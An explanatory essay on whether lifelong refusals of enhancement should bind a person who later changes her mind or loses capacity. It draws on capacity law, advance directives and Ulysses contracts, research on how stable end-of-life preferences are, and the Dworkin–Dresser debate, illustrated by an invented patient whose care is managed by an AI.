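# Honoring refusals of enhancement when people change: advance directives, Ulysses contracts and renewal

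## What happens to a refusal when the person who made it changes?

An enhancement is an intervention that raises a person's capacities beyond what restoring or keeping health requires, such as a drug that sharpens a healthy adult's memory or a genetic change meant to add decades to an ordinary lifespan. Some people refuse enhancements and mean the refusal to last for life. But people change their minds, and some later lose the ability to make complicated decisions. Doctors, judges and philosophers have argued for decades about what to do when a patient refuses a treatment and then changes in either way, but hardly anyone has written about lasting refusals of enhancement. Nearly all the available rules and arguments come from medicine and psychiatry, where patients are usually refusing a remedy for illness, and some of these rules and arguments fit enhancement badly.

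Ines is an invented case. At 30 she refuses all cognitive enhancement, meaning anything that would make her memory, attention or reasoning better than health requires. The AI system that manages her care keeps her records, deals with clinics and talks with her most days. She asks it to hold her to the refusal from then on. Suppose her life then goes in one of four ways.

- At 60, with a sound mind, she asks for an enhancement. She has thought about it for a year and believes she was wrong at 30.
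- At 85 she has dementia. An implant now exists that would restore much of her memory, and whenever somebody explains it to her she seems to want it.
- At 45, in a crisis that will last about two weeks, she demands a drug she had ruled out.
- At 50 she decides to try an enhancement for three months, and tells the AI to have it undone at the end whatever she wants by then. (Such an instruction is a reversal clause.) The three months pass and she will not give it up.

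### Capacity, directives and Ulysses contracts

Much depends on whether Ines has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do one or more of these four things. The impairment may be permanent or temporary. Old age does not prove incapacity, and a person who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity.

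In the United States the rules vary by state. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute that states can adopt, presumes that everyone has capacity until a court or an examining professional finds otherwise. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. The commission gives the example of a patient who cannot follow a complex medical choice but knows that she no longer wants her sister, with whom she has fallen out, to choose for her. So a diagnosis of dementia does not by itself stop Ines from deciding at 85. If she can understand a simple explanation of the implant and remember it long enough to weigh it, she is in the same legal position as at 60.

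An advance directive is an instruction a person gives, while they have capacity, about how to treat them once they lack it. It can name someone to decide for them, state what they want (a "living will"), or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that philosophers speak of "precedent autonomy" when a decision someone made with capacity governs their treatment after they lose it.

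With a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to overrule a choice that they themselves will make later. The name comes from Homer's story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the deadly Sirens sing, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The usual form in psychiatry is the self-binding directive. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might instruct clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode even if they refuse at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, this differs from an ordinary directive because the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, but German law does not.

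Writers differ over whether the later self is still capable when others intervene. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes agreements that others are to enforce when the patient is most likely still legally competent. The main worry in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* is how clinicians who intervene early can be sure that capacity is impaired.

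At 30, Ines asks her AI for a Ulysses contract in reverse. The psychiatric patient wants treatment despite a later refusal, while Ines wants others to withhold something despite a later request. Nobody would have to detain or inject her to honor the contract, which removes one objection to it. But she also lacks the usual justification, since she has no known illness that will distort her later choice.

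### What the ordinary legal rule settles

A capable person's present decision prevails over their directive, which takes effect only once they have lost capacity. In England, an advance refusal does not apply while the person can still consent to the treatment or refuse it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, they can also withdraw the refusal at any time while they have capacity, and they need not do so in writing. The Uniform Law Commission adopted the same principle that making a directive does not affect a capable person's right to decide. Once the person has lost capacity, English law treats a valid and applicable refusal as if they had made it, with capacity, when the question of treatment arises. The High Court had already held this in 2003, in a blood transfusion case cited in the official notes to the Act.

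That settles the legal question about Ines at 60. She has capacity, so her refusal from thirty years before does not bind her, and an AI that blocked her request by citing it would be overriding a competent adult. But no doctor has to supply the enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) describes the usual view that patients cannot demand from health professionals what lies outside health care's proper domain. The law also does not settle whether thirty years of conviction should count morally, for instance as a reason for the AI to ask her twice.

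If Ines's crisis at 45 is that she has lost her job and is frightened for her future, she is most likely capable, and her old refusal binds her no more than it would at 60. If she is delirious or manic and cannot weigh the information, the directive applies and the answer is no, at least until she recovers. The difficulty is telling which case it is. Under the American model statute, a person can object to a finding of incapacity, and clinicians must then treat her as capable until a court or a second examiner confirms the finding, unless delay would risk death or serious harm. While she is being treated as capable, she could revoke her refusal altogether.

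The commission offers states an optional "Ulysses clause" to close that gap. It lets a person make a mental health directive irrevocable during a psychiatric event she has specified in advance, provided that two witnesses are physically present when she signs. The clause keeps the directive in effect so that clinicians can follow it if they find during the event that she lacks capacity, but even this does not bind Ines while she has capacity. It covers only mental health care. Utah's legislature left the clause out of its version, the Utah Code's *Advance mental health care directive* (2025), in force since January 2026.

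Under the rule, Ines at 50 may keep the trial enhancement and the reversal clause no longer applies, because she understands, retains and weighs information at least as well as she did before. But the test of capacity measures only those abilities and does not consider where her wish to keep the enhancement came from. The enhancement itself may have produced that wish, which is presumably what she feared when she gave the instruction, and the rule does not address that fear.

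If Ines has lost capacity for this decision at 85, her refusal takes effect, but it is unclear whether she ever refused this implant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that whether a technology is an enhancement depends on its use. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Some philosophers define treatment as whatever brings a person back to the normal range for their age and sex. By that definition, giving Ines the memory of a typical woman of 85 is treatment, and giving her the memory of a 30-year-old probably is not. Others define treatment as a response to a diagnosable disease, which dementia plainly is. Whether her refusal covers the implant could therefore depend on the definition and on how much the implant improves her memory.

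Under English law, Ines's refusal could also fail to apply for two other reasons. She must have specified the treatment she was refusing, although everyday language is enough. The refusal also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances now exist which she did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision. A woman of 30 who writes "no cognitive enhancement" probably has not anticipated a dementia implant developed fifty years later.

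Statutes like these also may not cover enhancement. The American drafters define health care by its effect on an "illness, injury, or condition", and they want the definition read as broadly as possible, but it is unclear whether that includes improving a healthy brain. Even if Ines's refusal plainly covered the implant, what she decided would still conflict with what she now seems to want. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser took opposite sides on this kind of conflict.

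### When somebody else has to decide

If Ines cannot decide, a surrogate decides for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view is that the surrogate should honor her advance directive if she left one that covers the case. Otherwise, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, and turn to her best interests only when there is too little evidence for it.

Substituted judgment means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what this person would decide in the present circumstances if she had capacity from the moral claim that the surrogate ought to act on the answer. The American Medical Association tells physicians to help surrogates look for that answer in any advance directive, the patient's views about how to live, the way she has constructed her life story, and her attitudes to sickness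 and suffering. A best-interests decision is based instead on the pain an intervention would cause, its likely benefit, and the patient's quality of life as she experiences it.

Legal systems arrange these standards differently. England has no separate stage of substituted judgment. If no valid refusal applies, the decision-maker must act in Ines's best interests, considering her past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would have guided her. Under the American model statute, a surrogate turns to best interests only if the patient's directive and ascertainable wishes leave the matter open, and only then gives primary consideration to her present words and gestures. Ines's evident pleasure at the idea of the implant could therefore carry more weight in England than in an American state that had adopted the model.

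The orthodox order developed around patients who had lost consciousness and could have no new interests that conflicted with their old ones. But someone with dementia may forget that she once valued her intellect above everything, and go on enjoying music and her garden.

A further complication is that the implant might restore Ines's capacity, and she could then answer for herself. English decision-makers must consider whether a person is likely to regain capacity and must help her take part in the decision, and both duties seem to favor the implant. But the law upholds an unconscious patient's advance refusal of blood even if a transfusion might restore her ability to decide. The prospect of asking Ines afterwards therefore cannot override a refusal that clearly applies, though it carries more weight if nobody is sure that hers does.

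### What a long-lived AI adds

Families and doctors already face decisions like these routinely, usually with poor evidence. Roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack capacity when key medical decisions must be made, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Most people never write a directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that existing directives often fail to address the situation that arises. An AI could not formally take over as Ines's agent under the American model statute, which requires an agent to be an adult human being, but it could change the evidence available to her surrogate.

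A language model trained on a patient's own writings would have a far fuller record to work from. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal to use such a model to predict which treatment the patient would choose. They point out that human surrogates often predict wrongly, and that a directive may be many years old, while a model could draw on the patient's last few weeks. Two of the proposal's critics built an early prototype of a similar kind, which reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%, about as good as typical estimates for human surrogates or better.

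Having a lot of evidence about a person's views can mislead, though, when she has changed her mind. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a woman, Alice, who belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support from paralysed people. She has recently told a friend she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. A model trained on everything she wrote will tend to reproduce the old view because it appears most often. Marchegiani would instead have the AI retrieve Alice's statements verbatim, with dates and sources, and leave her family and clinicians to weigh them.

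Verbatim retrieval seems the better design for Ines. By 60 her record might hold thirty years of remarks against enhancement and a few months of second thoughts, and an average of the two would hide the second thoughts, which her surrogate needs to see. But verbatim retrieval reduces privacy, since it also exposes whatever else she and her friends said. Another objection, which Marchegiani takes from the bioethicist Annoni, is that attitudes scattered through a person's messages are not acts of self-determination in the way a directive is.

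An AI that talks with Ines most days can also ask about her refusal again while she still has capacity, whereas a daughter may find a directive in a drawer when it is too late to discuss it. When the first memory implants for dementia reach clinics, the AI could ask whether she means her refusal to cover them. Her answer would largely close the gap that English law leaves for circumstances she did not foresee. Earp and colleagues report a related suggestion that a predictive model could fill in a draft directive for the person to correct while she still can.

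But asking also influences her, and over fifty years of conversation the AI would help form the wishes it later retrieves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, although they made that choice right after a single short session. Doctors and daughters influence Ines too, but unlike the AI, they do not usually keep the only full record of what she thought beforehand.

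## How often do people change long-held refusals?

At 30, Ines expects her refusal to last for life. Nobody knows how likely that is, but there is related evidence. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked old or seriously ill people which treatments they would accept near the end of life, then asked them again months or years later. The questions are mostly about resuscitation, ventilators and other ways of keeping someone alive. None of the studies described below asked about enhancement, so applying their results to Ines takes some guesswork.

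### Why two reviews disagree

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had followed people over time. Only 24 gave enough data to calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same, and in 17 of those the share was above 70%. The studies differed so much in their questions, intervals and definitions of stability that the reviewers could not calculate an overall rate, and the 70% figure does not show how many people keep their preferences permanently.

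Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gathered 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients, and in ten of these at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured instability. They counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changed back, and used the highest figure where a study gave several.

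They also found that researchers who asked more often saw more change. Among the better studies, each extra interview was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who had changed at least once, while the length of the study made no measurable difference. The result is tentative because the analysis included only 15 studies. But if people were drifting steadily away from their old views, longer studies should show more change. Much of the change may therefore be back and forth.

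Studies with frequent interviews found similar results. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 patients whether living longer or comfort mattered more to them, and repeated the question monthly for up to three months. 68% never changed their answer, and the changes among the rest had no consistent direction. In another study, 189 people aged 60 and over with advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease answered questions at least every four months for up to two years. 35% went back and forth on whether they would undergo burdensome treatment to avoid death, and nearly half did so on whether they would risk disability. These changes were common even among people whose health was stable.

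Preferences seem steadier among people who live at home and are asked only twice. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) covers 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, Spain, who said whether they would want treatment in six situations of illness. Eighteen months later, 86% had not changed their preferences. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer interval and a national American sample. About 600 older adults said in 2012, and again in 2018, whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were seriously ill and close to death. Of these, 86% gave the same answer both times for a scenario with severe disability, and 76% for one with severe pain.

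The longest follow-up is of doctors who graduated from Johns Hopkins University between 1948 and 1964. They were asked which treatments they would want if irreversible brain damage left them unable to recognize people or speak understandably, but they were not dying. NEJM Clinician describes an early round in which 818 doctors, average age 69, answered in 1999 and again three years later. *Advance Directives, Medical Conditions, and Preferences for End-of-Life Care Among Physicians* (Gallo, Abshire and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to 12 years and 898 doctors. It grouped them into those who declined most treatments (61%), those who wanted most of them (14%) and those in between. Doctors moved between these groups at rates that stayed constant over the 12 years, and Gallo and colleagues recommend reassessing people's wishes periodically.

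### Do refusals last longer than acceptances?

People who refuse a treatment usually refuse it again when asked later. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences to go without a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to have it. In the American national sample, 92% of those who had refused treatment in the disability scenario refused again six years later, as did 86% in the pain scenario. Both figures are higher than those for the sample as a whole.

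Some of this advantage arises because refusal is the more common answer. About 84% of older Americans refuse treatment in the disability scenario. If everyone forgot their first answer and picked a new one at random in those proportions, 84% of the original refusers would still refuse the second time. The observed figure is 92%, which is not much higher. In the pain scenario, 73% would refuse again by chance, and 86% actually did. If most people came to accept enhancement, refusals of it would not have this statistical advantage.

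There are also exceptions. In Jabbarian and colleagues' cancer study, the patients whose preference never changed were evenly split between wanting to live longer and wanting comfort. Murali and colleagues cite a study in which patients who at first preferred less intensive treatment were more likely than others to change their goals.

The judgments behind a refusal may be less stable than the refusal itself. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary, describes research by Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and others in which older adults rated various conditions as better or worse than death. For four of the five worst conditions, including being unable to reason or remember, between a quarter and a third of those who had rated the condition worse than death later rated it better than death. Someone who refuses treatment because she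 thinks dementia is worse than death could therefore change her mind about dementia without ever revisiting the refusal.

Broader goals are sometimes more stable than specific preferences. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on frail older people who rated the importance of six goals over 24 weeks. Only 61% rated extending life consistently, but at least 80% were consistent on each of the other goals, such as staying comfortable or independent. This is a reason for Ines's AI to record why she refused as well as what she refused. The evidence is mixed, though, since Murali and colleagues found that goals and specific preferences changed at similar rates.

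### Illness, bereavement and directives

In Granada, people whose illnesses had increased or who had lost a relative were more likely to change their preferences. Age, sex, marital status and time in hospital made no difference. Murali and colleagues also link changes in preferences to health, distress, hopelessness and how well patients understood their prognosis. But in the 2014 review, only nine of the 24 studies with usable data had looked at changes in health, and they showed no consistent pattern.

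The people whose wishes changed least in this research already had advance directives. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 5,700 of them in the Netherlands for six years, with a questionnaire every 18 months. All belonged either to a right-to-die association or to a Christian patients' association that opposes actively ending life. Each time, about 97% to 98% of those who had just been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family said their wishes were unchanged or stronger.

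Those figures probably overstate stability. The researchers asked people whether they had changed, rather than comparing their answers from one questionnaire to the next. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* that false memories of past preferences are surprisingly common. People who join an association of this kind also tend to have firm views already.

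In each 18-month period, between 6% and 10% of the right-to-die members who had been through a life event altered their directive or wrote a new one. The odds of doing so were 1.3 times as high after a loved one's death, and 1.6 times as high for people in poor health as for people in very good health. Some of these changes may have clarified a wish rather than reversed it.

It is doubtful whether writing a directive makes people's wishes more stable. Auriemma and colleagues found more stability among people who had planned their care in advance, but Murali and colleagues found no clear effect, and in one of their studies patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die. Among the Johns Hopkins doctors, those without a directive tended to want more treatment, and those who wanted the most were less likely to give up that position. So people with a directive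 seem more likely to refuse treatment, but not necessarily to keep the same view.

### From 18 months to 30 years

Even the study of doctors covers less than half of the 30 years between Ines's refusal at 30 and her change of heart at 60, so any estimate for the whole period depends on an assumption. Suppose that 86% of people keep their refusal through each 18-month period, as in Granada. Thirty years contain 20 such periods, and 0.86^20 is about 0.049, so about 5% of people who refused at 30 would have kept the refusal without a break until 60.

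That estimate is probably much too low. Over six years, or four periods, the same method predicts that 55% will be unchanged, but Skolarus and colleagues found the same answer in 76% or 86% of cases, depending on the scenario. The calculation gives everyone a 14% chance of changing in every period, even people who have kept their refusal for 20 years. In reality some people hardly ever change, and they make up a growing share of those who remain as others change their minds. The calculation also leaves out people who change and then return to their old view, whom a survey with only two interviews would count as stable.

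Suppose that 72% of a population never change their answer, while the other 28% are so undecided that they might as well toss a coin each time. After 18 months, half of the undecided would give a different answer, so 86% of the population would appear unchanged, as in Granada. The figure would still be 86% after 30 years. Asking people more often would reveal more who had changed at least once, but running the study for longer would make no difference, which is roughly the pattern Murali and colleagues found.

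Real people are presumably somewhere between the two models. Lockhart and colleagues found that judgments became less stable as more time passed between interviews, so some of the change accumulates. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If 97% of people keep their wishes through each 18-month period, as the Dutch directive holders reported, a constant rate leaves 54% with the same wishes after 30 years instead of 5%.

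An AI that talks with Ines most days will hear far more wavering than a researcher who calls every 18 months. Murali and colleagues mention a study in which terminally ill patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood. If the AI treated every doubtful remark as a change of mind, it would often be wrong within days.

### Can people foresee their own changes?

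*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people generally underestimate how much they will change. Ines might reply that averages don't apply to her because she knows her own mind, but she may be underestimating her own change too. In the main study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then filled it in as they would have done ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to do in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected.

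The researchers found the same gap when they asked 2,717 people about basic values such as security and success, and 7,130 people about favorites such as music, food and hobbies. The gap for values shrank with age but remained among people over 50. Older people also remembered and expected less change than younger people did.

Nobody in these studies made a prediction and was then tested again ten years later. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a separate American survey that measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. On a scale where a higher number means less change, actual change in that survey was 0.52, while remembered change in their own study was 0.51 and predicted change was 0.65. This suggests that people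 remembered past change accurately but predicted too little future change. But Jarrett points out that the two surveys used different questionnaires, which weakens the comparison.

The writer David Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of five favorites has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet a sensible person would expect one or two of the five to change. Predicting no change on every item is therefore not a mistake. But the gap also appeared in another part of the research, in which 1,163 people said only how much they had changed or would change "as a person". The objection has less force there, because anyone who expected to change in some unknown way could have said so.

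Later studies have followed the same people to check their predictions, but those predictions were about life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019) used three rounds of a survey of 2,390 American adults and found that most either predicted accurately or expected too much change. In a reply, *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), Quoidbach and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argue that average satisfaction can stay level while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. Harris and Busseri stood by their finding in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020). The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, using data on about 5,000 Japanese and American adults, found that the tendency to underestimate future change differs between cultures.

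The illusion is plausible but unsettled, and satisfaction with life is very different from a conviction about enhancement. Even so, Ines's certainty at 30 is weak evidence about what she will think at 60. Ellenberg's point also applies to her. "I will still refuse" may be the best single guess even if there is a substantial chance it is wrong.

### What is missing for enhancement

Robinson and colleagues found 39 studies of how older people's wishes change, all about care in the last year of life. Thirty-four took place in North America or Europe, and only two specifically recruited people over 80. In the studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white. We can infer little from this evidence about most of the world's 85-year-olds, and even less about 30-year-olds.

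Because of Ines's age, the medical figures probably overstate how likely she is to keep her refusal. If values shift more in early adulthood, as people in the 2013 research remembered, someone who refuses at 30 will go through more change than someone who refuses at 68. But serious illness can unsettle a patient's wishes in ways that a healthy woman of 40 may never experience, which would make the figures understate how likely she is to keep it.

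Enhancements will also change more than ventilators do. If Ines refuses a memory implant because the surgery is dangerous, that reason may disappear within ten years as the surgery becomes safer, whereas a belief that people should live with the minds they were born with does not depend on the technology. She may also feel pressure because most of her colleagues have the implant, which has no close parallel in decisions about resuscitation. Studies of end-of-life care cannot show how much these differences affect whether people change their refusals.

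To learn how often people change long-held refusals of enhancement, researchers would have to ask young adults which enhancements they refuse and why, then question the same people every few years for decades. Polling a new sample each time would miss changes that cancel out. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of older Americans who wanted life-prolonging treatment despite severe pain barely moved, from 27.4% to 27.0%, while about a quarter of the people Skolarus and colleagues followed individually changed their answer.

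## Does an earlier refusal bind someone who can no longer decide?

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, before her illness, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022) retells the case this way, but some accounts, such as Dale's *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, treat the directive as real.

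Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive, both out of respect for Margo's autonomy and for her own good. Rebecca Dresser disagreed. As with Margo, Ines's old refusal seems to conflict with what she wants now, at 85. But if doctors honor Margo's refusal, she dies, whereas Ines would live on without an implant that might let her decide for herself again.

### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

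In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) rejects a common reason for respecting decisions that seem bad for the person making them, which is that people usually know their own interests better than others do. He calls this the evidentiary view. Many smokers believe that smoking is bad for them, and we let them smoke anyway. We also let a patient turn down treatment he knows he needs so that somebody else can have it. Neither person claims to be serving his own interests, so our reason for respecting his choice cannot be that he is a good judge of them.

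Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, which holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own sense of what is important, even if some do it badly. This requires a general ability to see particular decisions in the context of a whole life. The legal test of capacity is different because it concerns one decision at a time. A woman with mild dementia might be unable to follow the risks of brain surgery but still run her life by stable values, and Dworkin thinks she would then keep her right to autonomy. Someone with severe dementia has lost the general ability. Others must still act in her interests, but they no longer have to defer to her present choices as they would to a capable adult's.

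How much weight a directive deserves depends on which of the two views we accept. If we defer to people because they are good judges of their own interests, a person's directive about dementia deserves little weight, since she wrote it before she had dementia. On the integrity view it deserves a lot, because in deciding how others should treat her in dementia, she is deciding what kind of life she will have led.

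Autonomy might still protect only present decisions. Dworkin tests this idea with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and asked doctors to ignore him if he later begs for one. If he begs with a clear mind, they should give him the blood, even if everyone is sure he will be appalled the next day. But suppose the accident that made him need blood also deranged him, and that after a transfusion he would recover his senses and be appalled. Dworkin thinks giving him blood would then violate his autonomy, although he is asking for it. The man regrets the transfusion in both cases, so regret cannot explain the difference. His earlier decision stands in the second case because, while deranged, he lacks the ability to overturn it.

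Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences" for dementia. If a patient refused treatment years ago and now pleads to live, treating her violates her autonomy. Doctors may have other good reasons to treat her, such as humanity, but they cannot say they are respecting her right to decide. Dworkin's limit on the argument also matters for Ines, because he says precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision made with the patient's present circumstances in mind. Evidence that refusing would have been in character is not enough, because autonomy is supposed to let people construct their own lives, and such a guess lets others do it for them.

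### Is it also best for Margo?

Dworkin's second argument is that letting a happy woman die of a curable illness would be best for her, though it seems cruel. The argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels as we live it, such as the pleasure of a good meal or a walk in the woods. Critical interests concern whether our lives go as we believe they should. Dworkin's own included being close to his children and having some success in his work.

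A past experiential interest stops mattering once the person can no longer enjoy the thing. A woman's love of dolls at six is no reason to give her one at 85. But a critical interest does not depend on anyone feeling satisfied. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sailor cares about preserving his beautiful wooden boat, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he has died.

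Dworkin argues that Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests. But she is still the same person, he argues, and her last opinion was that dementia at the end of her life would spoil it. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins, 2014) explains that Dworkin judges what is good for her by its effect on her whole life, much as we judge a poem's last stanza by its effect on the poem. Since he ranks critical interests above experiential ones, he concludes that it is better for Margo to die than to go on enjoying her painting.

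Both the ranking and the comparison with a poem are open to doubt. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, objects that a tiny gain in someone's critical interests cannot matter more than sparing them intense, prolonged pain. Hawkins argues that improving the overall shape of a person's life is never, by itself, a reason to do something for that person's good.

Carter criticizes the ideal of integrity itself. At 18, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a career in music, but no longer believes this. If integrity requires people to keep their early convictions, hardly anyone has it, and it is not obviously worth having. If it requires only that we can trace how one set of convictions led to another, then Margo's contentment is a further development in her story and does not spoil it. Dworkin's argument about her best interests needs a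 requirement between these two, and it is hard to say what that would be.

### Dresser's objections

Dresser doubts that people know enough to make such decisions in advance. In her slides, *Advance Care Planning*, she points out that people tend to overestimate how much illness will reduce their well-being, and that negative stereotypes of dementia can distort their choices. There are also too many possible treatments for anyone to consider them all. A healthy person who turns out to be wrong about her future can revise her plans, but a directive can deprive someone with dementia of that opportunity.

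Dale answers on Dworkin's behalf that people constantly make decisions without knowing how things will turn out. Margo might also have refused treatment even if she had known she would be happy. Hawkins imagines such a patient, Rupina, who knows when she signs her directive that some people with dementia are content but does not want her life to end in dementia. Hawkins still thinks antibiotics would be best for Rupina, but leaves open whether respect for her autonomy should prevail. Dresser's point about ignorance is therefore a good reason to distrust many actual directives, but it does not refute Dworkin's principle. Hawkins also notes that many patients with Alzheimer's are frequently afraid or anxious, so pessimism about dementia is not always a mistake.

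A second objection is that the present patient has to live with the decision, or die from it. Doctors can affect only her present and future, so Dresser sees no use in serving interests she no longer has. Franklin-Hall quotes her as saying that it is "nonsense" to claim that matters such as dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Dworkin's reply is that we can satisfy a past critical interest now, as with the sailor's boat, and that Margo's convictions remain her most important interests even though she has forgotten them. (Dresser has also suggested that severe dementia may produce a different person, which would undermine the directive for another reason.)

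Dresser's third objection, as Carter reports it, is that many of us take life one day at a time, and the line between our serious projects and our enjoyments is blurred. Dworkin had partly answered this in 1986, when he said that autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives whether or not they use it. This answer defends his argument about autonomy better than his argument about best interests, because if Margo never thought much about her life as a whole, the directive may be a poor guide to what would make that life better.

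In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

### Can someone with dementia still have authority?

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejects Dworkin's premise that patients with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives, she divides this capacity into two abilities, holding values and acting on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still believe that helping others is good, but be too confused to work out how to do it. Jaworska thinks the ability to hold values matters most, and that a surrogate can help the person act on them.

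According to Carter, Jaworska looks for three signs that a person values something rather than just wanting it: she thinks she is right to care about it, it affects her sense of her own worth, and she thinks it matters apart from how it makes her feel. Suppose a woman who prized her independence refused in advance to have her life prolonged with Alzheimer's. She has since lost that commitment, but she still values her ties to her family. Jaworska would let her present values decide, while Dworkin would follow the refusal if she could no longer run her life by her own values.

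Carter suggests that Dworkin might respond by comparing dementia to a powerful hallucinogen. If someone on the drug announced values that clashed with everything they had believed before, we would not treat those values as really theirs. Dementia alters the mind too, so perhaps the values it leaves behind are not genuine either. But the person who took the drug can disown what they said once it wears off, which the woman with dementia will never be able to do. Her attachment to her family may also have lasted all her life.

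Jaworska also argues that Margo's survival could matter more than her directive even if she no longer has any values. A few years of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while Margo would lose the rest of her life if the directive were followed.

Seana Shiffrin, in a chapter of *Dworkin and his critics*, requires even less of the patient. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks that an important part of autonomy is controlling one's own experience by making choices, so someone who can still form preferences and act on them has a will that deserves protection, even if those preferences express no deeper values. Dworkin could reply that living by one's values matters far more than this ability, so the earlier self should still prevail in a conflict. But he would need a further argument, because the greater importance of one ability does not show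 that it should take priority in every conflict, however much the present patient stands to lose.

### Looking for authentic preferences

Carter proposes asking which of the patient's preferences are authentic instead of weighing autonomy against best interests. Adapting an idea from the philosopher John Christman, Carter counts a preference as authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it. Margo can't reflect in this way, so Carter thinks her decision-makers must do it for her, using what she says and how she behaves. They should imagine Margo as she is now, but able to reflect, because the woman who signed the directive did not know what this life would be like. Since Margo is consistently happy, Carter concludes that she would disown the directive.

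Directives keep some force under this test. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation because she did not want to live with dementia and because she did not want doctors to break her ribs for a small chance of success. Her happiness is evidence against the first reason but not the second, so doctors should still withhold resuscitation. This works only if people record their reasons.

One objection is that if Margo regained the ability to reflect on her life, she might also regain her old concern about how it ends. Carter replies that this does not matter because dementia has no cure, so Margo will never recover that concern. Even if this reply works for Margo, it fails for Ines, because the implant could restore her.

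Franklin-Hall thinks that Dworkin and Jaworska both make the mistake of giving all the authority either to the person's present outlook or to her past one. He illustrates the problem with Ms. Bell, who always wanted certain heirlooms to stay in her family. At 85 her dementia has made her indifferent to them, though she still cares about other things, and by 88 she no longer cares about anything. On Jaworska's account, keeping the heirlooms in the family would stop being good for Ms. Bell at 85 and become good for her again at 88, which is very odd.

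Franklin-Hall proposes considering each of a person's values separately. If she gave up a value while she could still understand why she had held it, she revised it, and it no longer counts. If disease took away her ability to understand it, she never changed her mind, and it remains part of what is good for her, alongside whatever she cares about now. To weigh the earlier value against her present concerns, we should imagine her healthy self looking with sympathy at her present life, knowing she is about to live it, and ask what that healthy self would want.

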